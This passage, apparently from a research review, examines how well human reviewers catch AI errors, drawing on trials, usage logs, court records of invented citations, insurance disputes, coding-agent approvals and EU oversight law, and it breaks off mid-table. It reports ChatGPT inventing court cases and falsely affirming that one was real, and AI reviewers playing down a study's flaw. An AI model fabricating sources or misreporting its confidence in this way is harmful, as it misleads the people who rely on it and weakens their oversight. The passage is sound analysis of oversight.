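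Training in the use of AI doesn't fully protect doctors from its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which, according to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictional cases. They could choose whether to consult suggestions from GPT-4o, which were error-free for one group and contained clinically significant errors planted by the researchers for the other. About 70% of each group consulted them, and the group with flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

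However, this trial compared bad advice with good advice instead of with no advice, so part of the difference may come from good suggestions helping one group rather than bad ones harming the other.

Less experienced doctors may benefit most from AI while being least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. When the models gave biased answers, much of the improvement disappeared.

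### Does a reviewer improve on the AI alone?

A reviewer improves an AI's work by correcting its errors, but can also make it worse by changing correct outputs. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a share f of its wrong outputs and spoils a share s of its right ones. The final accuracy is

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a) × f is greater than a × s. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil, so the reviewer has to be more careful about making changes.

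Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, report two studies that show this problem. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave their own answer, talked to an AI model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

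Reviewers were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. They corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers, or 37.5%. Their final score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, or 18%. At these rates, reviewers would improve on the model's accuracy only if it was right less than about 68% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time and they still corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers, they would have to reject fewer than 2% of its right answers to improve on it.

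In practice, people would probably reject fewer answers from a better model, but they might also correct fewer of its errors. Some of their success also depended on flaws in the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, it switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its answers, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Consistent errors would be harder to catch.

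The second study gave reviewers much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers first saw a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of points to investigate.

The people with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Participants each spent about 16 hours on research but did no better than someone who had accepted every AI answer. Ten other people who did the research without AI help scored 73%.

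Participants were on average more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research was of some use. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. They suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of an answer, even if its conclusion was wrong. Later participants could earn a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer, but this didn't prevent the effect.

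These results come from old models and non-experts, so they don't show that a specialist would fail to improve on the AI. An earlier paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, and better than either alone when people were better at it. Working together reduced performance on decisions but improved it on content creation.

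Few of those experiments involved today's kind of AI, and studies from 2022 and 2023 no longer showed a clear average loss. But a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar result. A language model alone scored higher than physicians working with or without its help.

### Do people cancel the gains from better models?

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how people's work changes as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the results from 0 to 7. They also graded the models' own answers on tasks that needed only analysis and writing.

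| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3–3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5–6, with the best above 6 |
| People with a model, weak or strong | About 4.35 |

A model trained with ten times as much computing power scored about half a point higher on its own. But people given a stronger model showed no sign of producing better work. They improved on the weaker models' answers and did worse than the strongest models would have done alone.

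In Merali's study, participants did the task themselves with a chatbot available, and were not given a finished draft to approve or correct. The study therefore doesn't show that human review cancels the quality gains of better models. Some participants may have asked for help with only part of the task, or rewritten a good answer. A reviewer who starts with a complete draft and changes only what is clearly wrong might preserve much more of its quality.

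Participants had a reason to aim for a high grade, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. This suggests that they often failed to get, recognise or keep the model's best work. Merali's result is a warning about letting people freely rewrite good AI drafts, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who check drafts for errors. The lack of a clear trend also doesn't prove that better models made no difference.

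Stronger models did save time, with people finishing tasks about 8% faster for each year of progress in the models. This resembles Lijo's prediction that better models speed up reviewed work without reducing the errors that get past reviewers, although Merali measured overall quality, not those errors.

### Where review with AI worked: the Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for people working with AI comes from a trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

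*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader. Radiologists therefore did about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200. This 45% reduction is close to the 44.3% fall in reading work recorded in the trial.

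| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers missed at screening and diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had a higher detection rate without more false alarms. The difference in later cancers could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

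The detection figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer cancers diagnosed later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening or within the two-year follow-up. Finding them early may still save lives, but these results can't show how many.

The trial shows that AI can help radiologists find more cancers while doing less work. It doesn't show that radiologists improve on the AI, because no group of women was screened by the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's risk score from the effect of its help in finding suspicious areas.

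The Swedish trial's results are much better than those of Dratsch and colleagues, probably because its AI was much more accurate. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately made their AI wrong on 30% of the later scans to see what radiologists would do. In the Swedish trial, the AI's benefits could outweigh any automation bias.

Another approach prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgement. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, also described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set limit, a group of radiologists discussed the case even if neither reader had flagged it. The AI could therefore add suspicious cases for discussion but could not lead a reader to judge a scan clear. This method worked better than conventional reading by two radiologists.

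### Routing decides which errors a reviewer can catch

In the Swedish trial, at least one person still read every scan. Other organisations save more time by sending only some outputs to a person, so reviewers cannot correct errors in outputs that the routing software rates as safe.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how unreliable score-based routing to human reviewers can be. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions. The versions were almost equally accurate, agreeing with human labels on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions. Yorke then applied the same routing rule to each version. The software derived a score from the probabilities the model gave to possible labels, and flagged for human review any output that scored below 0.99.

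The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The table compares the default instructions with a version that told the model to reason step by step first. The last two rows follow from Yorke's percentages.

| | Default instructions | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the human ones | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Matching labels among unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
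| Questions for a person to review | 432 | About 11 |
| Mismatched labels that no reviewer sees | About 126 | About 372 |

With the default instructions, a reviewer would look at 36% of the outputs and see about 65% of the mismatches, so the rule helps to find errors. With step-by-step reasoning, even a perfect reviewer could correct hardly any of the mismatches. An organisation that looked only at the model's accuracy would not notice this difference.

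Part of the problem is technical, because when the model reasons before answering, the software may take the score from a point before the final label and so measure the model's confidence in something else. Yorke therefore doesn't conclude that reasoning makes models more confident. No real reviewers took part, and some of the human labels may be wrong. But the experiment shows that an organisation has to test its routing rule as well as its reviewers.

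Sending only disputed outputs to a person has a similar weakness. All eight versions gave the same label on 908 questions, but that label differed from the human label on 191 of them. A reviewer who saw only questions where the versions disagreed would miss all 191. An organisation can find such errors by also checking a random sample of the outputs that its software rates as safe.

### Should a refusal to publish count as success?

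Reviewers can also reject an output completely. This keeps errors from reaching users but leaves the organisation without the work it wanted. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) counts such rejections as successes, which makes a large difference to its results.

In one experiment, AI agents carried out small social science studies using health surveys and historical population records. In 100 runs, the agents worked from start to finish without human decisions. In another 100, people had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the finished paper. These runs also used fixed code to prepare and analyse the data, instead of code that the AI wrote. Three experts graded the results without being told which system had produced them.

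The main finding is that 72% of the unsupervised runs failed, compared with 16% of the supervised ones. But the grades for individual parts of the work tell a different story:

| Problems per 100 runs | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Study not feasible with the available data | 63 | 17 |
| Weak evidence of cause and effect | 69 | 35 |
| Inconsistent results or conclusions | 71 | 22 |
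| Runs counted as failures | 72 | 16 |

In the supervised runs, each problem occurred in more runs than were counted as failures. This is possible because Zhu and colleagues counted a run with a serious flaw as a failure only if the system went ahead with the paper. If a person refused to publish it, they counted the refusal as successful containment.

They don't report the number of refusals, but their figures imply at least 19, because 35 supervised runs had weak evidence of cause and effect and only 16 counted as failures. At most 81 papers therefore went ahead, and at least 20% of those had a serious flaw. If only a sound paper counts as success, at least 35% of the supervised runs failed. That is still a large improvement on 72%, but the reduction is at best twofold, not fourfold as reported.

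Counting refusals as successes makes sense for readers, who are better off without a misleading paper. In one run, the AI proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A standard test showed that the groups were already changing differently before the scheme began, so comparing them could not establish the scheme's effect. The AI reviewers initially played this down, but the human reviewer refused to publish the study.

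However, a refusal is a failed attempt for someone who needs an answer. This measure does not count refusals as failures, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have a failure rate of 0%. Studies of review stages should therefore report how many outputs the reviewer approves and how many of those are wrong. The refusals may also have weakened the blinding, because only supervised runs could end in a refusal.

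Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies to separate the effect of human decisions from that of fixed code, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Failed runs | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Both safeguards seem to help, and the failure rate was lowest when they were used together. But the difference between 20% and 35% is only three runs, so it could easily be chance, and refusals may account for some of the apparent benefit of human decisions. The researchers didn't record how long people spent on each decision, so it is hard to judge whether the supervision was worth the time it took.

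### What helps reviewers, and what it costs

A natural remedy for automation bias is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's output. Islam and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice. It reduced over-reliance, but people liked it less than easier designs.

It also requires reviewers who know the subject. Recchia and colleagues had everyone record an initial judgement, but in the first study only 55% of these judgements were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People with so little knowledge had no good reason to stick to their own answer. ScreenTrustCAD suggests that radiologists' independent judgements are much more useful.

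A full independent judgement can take as long as doing the work without AI, in which case the AI saves no time. This method therefore suits tasks that experts can do quickly, or large tasks where they can judge one important part independently, for example by calculating an operating margin before seeing the AI's figure.

Showing reviewers the case for the opposite answer may be an easier way to help them catch a model's errors. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before their conversation. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the improvement in overall accuracy, from 69% to 73%, could be due to chance.

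Warnings about specific outputs have worked in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models of different families. This group scored significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning.

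A coloured light takes only moments to read, so this could be one of the least time-consuming ways to help a reviewer. It also did better than the uncertainty displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested on ordinary readers, perhaps because those displays relied on overconfident scores from a single older model. But the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the lights made the difference. The three models may also miss natural errors more often than planted ones, and when all three miss an error, the reviewer will see a reassuring colour beside it.

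Organisations can also estimate their reviewers' miss rate directly by planting outputs with known errors in the normal work and counting how many the reviewers catch. They then remove any that were missed before anyone uses them. An accurate estimate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer misses five out of 20, the best estimate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. At 12 minutes per review, those 20 checks take four hours.

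Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. Beck and colleagues propose testing this by spreading known errors throughout a task. Their own experiment controlled only whether the first three figures were wrong, and that had no effect on later performance. So far, the evidence better supports using planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

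## Records and cases from everyday use

In everyday use, people decide for themselves whether to open a source, question a claim or approve a request. Conversation logs, browsing histories and court decisions record some of those choices, but none shows how many AI errors people encountered and how many they caught.

### How often users question a chatbot

In the logs that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims. The logs contain 489,283 pairs of messages, each an assistant's answer and the user's next reply. Some came from conversations that people had shared publicly, and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to contribute their chats. A language model classified the replies.

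The 28.7% includes both requests for support, such as "What is your source?", and corrections, such as "The notice says Monday." Neither kind of reply shows that the user found an error. People can dispute a correct answer, and "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the system that made the claim.

Much of the questioning occurs in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned or disputed at least 71% of the answers. About 14% of conversations about technical help fell into that group, compared with 5% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users learn of an error without checking when a program won't run, but can easily miss a wrong date in a letter.

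Users were also more likely to question or dispute an answer that contained a web address. The address may have given them something to check, or they may have been asking about more disputed topics. The logs don't show which explanation is right, and fewer than 5,000 answers contained an address.

The gap between the share of answers that appeal to an authority and the share that give a web address also looks larger in the logs than it really is. In a small audit, only 67% of the phrases the software flagged as appeals to authority were flagged correctly. Correcting for this lowers the share of such answers from 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with an address. Links are most likely to be missing from saved ChatGPT and Gemini conversations, which have no separate field for sources. Perplexity's records have this field, but 40% of its answers with citation-like wording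 had no saved source.

The logs don't record clicks, so a user who opened three sources, confirmed the answer and moved on to the next question looks the same as one who accepted it without checking. The last answer in a conversation has no reply, so the data don't include it, even though it may be the one the user acts on.

### Clicks from AI search summaries

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on data from 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. In April, the researchers repeated the participants' 68,879 unique Google searches and found an AI summary on 18% of the results pages. They then looked at what each person had done after searching.

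| Next step after a Google results page | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The researchers may have missed some clicks. They compared each visit with only the first three sources in a summary, and the summary they collected in April may have differed from the one the person saw in March. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have opened a cited source on only 3% of visits. That is much less checking than in Ouyang and Narechania's small experiment, where students asked to judge accuracy may have opened about one source per ChatGPT answer.

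A low click rate doesn't show how many errors people accepted, because Pew did not grade the summaries. Many searches also need no check, such as one for a half-remembered film title that the reader recognises on sight.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. After accounting for the length and wording of the search and each person's habits, they still found that people were less likely to click when a summary appeared. They don't claim that the summaries caused this, because Google may show summaries for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

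A field experiment from early 2026 tested whether the summaries cause people to click less. According to the researchers' account in ProMarket, an economics publication, more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group. Over two weeks, the appearance of a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Readers who don't open another page lose little if the answer they already have is correct, but if it is wrong, they miss a chance to find a page that contradicts it.

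People follow links from ChatGPT less often than from Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People followed a link to an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1% of Google queries. About 74% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site in those ten months, compared with about 10% for Google. These figures exaggerate how much less often people check ChatGPT's answers, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that involve no web search, such as drafting an email. Some of the recorded visits were probably for shopping or using a tool rather than checking an answer.

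In a February 2026 survey, 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those 65 or over.

### How researchers check their references

Researchers have more reason than most people to check a source, because they publish under their own names. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about how they handle references. Of 94 respondents, 39 (41.5%) admitted to copying reference entries into their papers without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 (76.7%) said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they were reviewing.

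With samples this small, the true share could plausibly be from 32% to 52% for copying entries unchecked and from 59% to 88% for reviewers. The researchers recruited through social media and by emailing 300 people from the author lists and programme committees of leading conferences, so the respondents may not be typical. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Xu and colleagues suspect these respondents did so, because 86.7% reported that they verify references, but 41.5% copy entries unchecked.

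The 41.5% also doesn't measure trust in AI, because most respondents get their reference entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and people copied faulty entries long before chatbots existed. One wrong title for a 2020 paper appears in 16 papers in the study, probably copied from a cite button on the site that hosts the original. A closer measure is the share of AI users who said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them, which was 13 of 75 (17%).

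Xu and colleagues also examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences. They confirmed 739 invalid citations, about one in 3,000, that both authors and reviewers had missed. The share of papers with at least one averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Most records of AI failures lack the total number of cases needed to calculate such rates. The rise is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools but does not prove that they caused it. The study also can't show how many fake references reviewers caught, since authors would have removed those before publication.

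### Invented cases in court filings

Law has the best public record of invented sources because lawyers and judges look up the cases cited in a filing more often than readers of a scientific paper look up its references, and because courts publish their decisions.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in 2023. A passenger was suing the airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca read the document for flow and grammar and signed it without looking up the cases. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court.

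*AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that the passenger's lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (Ambrogi, 2023) reports that the judge wrote that they might have escaped sanctions if they had admitted the problem soon after the other side raised it. The lawyers were therefore penalized partly for failing to check the cases and partly for misleading the court afterwards.

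An invented case can also reach a court through an ordinary web search. In November 2026, British judges criticised a senior prosecutor who had relied on a nonexistent case. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

Charlotin's database records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) counts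 more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

The numbers fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models. Some of it may disappear as more cases are added, because courts take time to rule and he takes time to find their decisions. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

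The number of court filings found to contain invented cases doesn't measure how well lawyers check AI drafts, because the errors they catch before filing don't appear in the public record. If AI tools put invented cases into 100,000 drafts and lawyers caught 98% of those drafts before filing, 2,000 would reach a court. The same number would reach a court if the tools put invented cases into only 4,000 drafts and lawyers caught half.

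Not every escaped error becomes a case either, because the other side may not notice it or the judge may ignore it. Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, avoided this problem by searching millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for invalid case citations, whether or not anyone had complained about them. They found no spike in invalid citations. One explanation they give is that people often miscite cases, and these ordinary mistakes could hide a modest number of invented citations. The 712 decisions known at the end of 2025 would also barely show among millions of filings. The study therefore suggests that AI had not flooded the courts with invented cases by 2025, but it can't rule out several times as many as the database contains.

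Invented cases are also the easiest kind of error to catch. The free lookup tool that Hicks describes compares a citation with more than 18 million others and takes the user to the decision if there is one. Checking whether the decision supports the lawyer's point still requires a careful reading. Some errors are even harder to catch. In one test of AI-written legal briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. If lawyers start looking up every citation, the database will stop growing, but these harder errors could continue unnoticed.

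### A government report with invented references

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report assessed the computer system that the government uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations.

Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that she had not written, on a subject outside her field. He then found other references to works that did not exist. In October the department published a revised version, from which Deloitte had removed these references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. It did not say that the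 model had caused the errors, and the department said that the recommendations were unchanged.

The recommendations may well be sound, but nobody could have confirmed them from the sources in the original report. Reviewers at Deloitte and the department missed the errors, and Rudge found them because he happened to know the supposed author's work. A junior employee could have checked in a few hours at most whether each listed book existed.

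*A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) described similar problems in a publication by another large consulting firm. Two cases can't establish how common the problem is, because outsiders never see most consulting reports.

### Insurance claims rejected in bulk

In two American insurance disputes, critics say reviewers approved a computer's recommendations without examining the patient's case. The disputes involve different systems, neither of which is a language model, and they differ in their evidence and alleged faults, though commentators often discuss them together.

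| | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | PxDx flags claims where the test or procedure doesn't match the diagnosis on an approved list | nH Predict estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital |
| When it is used | After treatment, to decide on payment | During care, while the patient may still be in a nursing home |
| Alleged fault | Doctors rejected flagged claims in batches without opening the files | Staff followed the estimate even when the patient's own doctors disagreed |
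| Source of the main figures | Company documents that journalists obtained | The patients' legal complaint |
| The company's reply | The system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost care and doesn't deny treatment | The estimate guides staff and doesn't decide coverage |

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reports that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents behind the investigation are accurate, the doctors signed the rejections without reviewing the files. The average time doesn't show how many rejections were wrong. A simple rule that checks a test against a list of diagnoses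 could be right nearly every time, or it could wrongly reject the claims of every patient with an unusual reason for the test.

In the UnitedHealth case, the families of patients who had died allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The complaint also estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those patients probably had stronger cases than the rest, and nobody has examined the other 99.8% of denials, so critics are wrong to describe the figure, as they often do, as a 90% error rate. The families further allege that managers expected staff to keep each patient's stay very close to the computer's estimate. If so, the reviewers may have approved decisions they knew were wrong, which is a different problem from automation bias and wouldn't be solved by better training.

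In 2025, federal judges let parts of both lawsuits continue and dismissed other parts. The rulings mean only that some of the claims would be legally valid if the facts were as the patients describe. The judges did not decide whether either company did what it is accused of.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software. By default, many ask for permission before they change a file or run a command, which makes each request a small review stage. Software companies can count the approvals exactly.

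Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The company offered this as a sign that people stop paying attention, and cited it when introducing a feature that lets a second AI model decide on many requests. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show inattention. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. To find out whether users read the requests, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful ones they approved, or how long each decision took.

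Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

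This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, and it fits the checking theory, in which a reviewer who expects few errors checks less. This approach works only for mistakes that a person can notice and reverse. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but it is too late to step in after the agent has deleted a database. The logs also don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments.

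### When reviewers run out of time

AI can also help people produce more material than reviewers can read. arXiv posts research papers before peer review, and its moderators check that each one is suitable scholarship. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) calls the limit a stopgap and describes a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope".

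The cap limits how much of the moderators' time each author can take up, but it doesn't improve any single check. It treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone with three generated ones. It also didn't immediately reduce the load. Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, perhaps because many more people were each submitting one or two papers.

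Moderators do not normally check references, and adding this to their work would be hard. Software cleared almost all of the 2.2 million citations in a study by Xu and colleagues, but 16 people still needed about a month to check 2,530 suspicious ones by hand. A full check would have been impossible without the software.

### What the law requires of human reviewers

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely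 too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, if a poor photograph misleads one of them, it will probably mislead the other too.

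*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares 41 policies with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of the policies assume that reviewers can spot and correct a system's mistakes, but the research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably. Green concludes that requiring human oversight can legitimise a flawed system, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who has the final word. It also lets officials shift the blame for an error from the people who chose the system to the employee who operates it.

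Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all, and then show with evidence that its staff could oversee it as planned. The public could examine the agency's case before it went ahead.

Defenders of review rules can reply that a duty to check is useful even when people perform it badly, because it settles who is responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel saw nothing improper about lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give them a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. He didn't have to work out why ChatGPT had invented the cases or whether its maker was at fault. Courts have since made the duty more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires verification that the legal authorities in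 a filing "exist and are accurately cited".

This reply is convincing for lawyers, who can look up a case in a minute, can choose how long to spend on a filing, and face a penalty if they don't check. It is much weaker for an employee who must approve thousands of decisions a day or who risks discipline for disagreeing with the computer's output. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in such positions can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

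Whether a review rule protects anyone depends on the reviewer's time, knowledge and freedom to reject an output. Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers some of this by requiring reviewers to have competence and authority. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

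## Independent tests of finished products

An outside tester can measure how often a finished product is wrong by giving it questions with known answers. Records of everyday use seldom show this, because nobody has graded most of the answers in them.

### How testers build a product test

A tester starts by choosing questions that resemble real work. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research tools, US law firms supplied 200 questions of the kind their lawyers answer in everyday practice, along with reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. The vendors did not see the questions, so they could not prepare their products for them.

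The tester then has to choose how to put questions to the product. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used the ordinary website, as a patient would, and opened a new conversation for every question so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. This is slow, so many researchers use software to send questions straight to the underlying model. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, collected nearly 1,700 answers this way. The quicker method leaves out the hidden instructions, warning banners and other features that a company adds to its product, and these can change the result.

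Experts usually set the standard for a correct answer, but they don't always agree. Both medical studies tested triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, three physicians independently rated the urgency of each case and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.90. All three co-wrote the paper, and they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 50 outside clinicians to rate psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time (a kappa of 0.50). Psychiatric urgency is harder to judge, which may explain much of the gap. Still, some of the errors a test counts against a product may reflect disagreement between doctors.

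Blind grading prevents a product's reputation from affecting its score. Vals AI removed details that could identify a product, had at least two lawyers or law librarians grade each answer, and sent every score of zero to another grader. It also gave the same questions to practising lawyers, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. This human baseline helps buyers interpret a product's score, since 75% could be poor or excellent depending on how hard the questions are.

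### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, began testing it two days later. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with measurements such as blood test results added. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. They tested each of the 60 cases under all 16 combinations of these conditions, which produced 960 answers.

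Each prompt told the chatbot to pick one of four letters:

| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home |
| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks |
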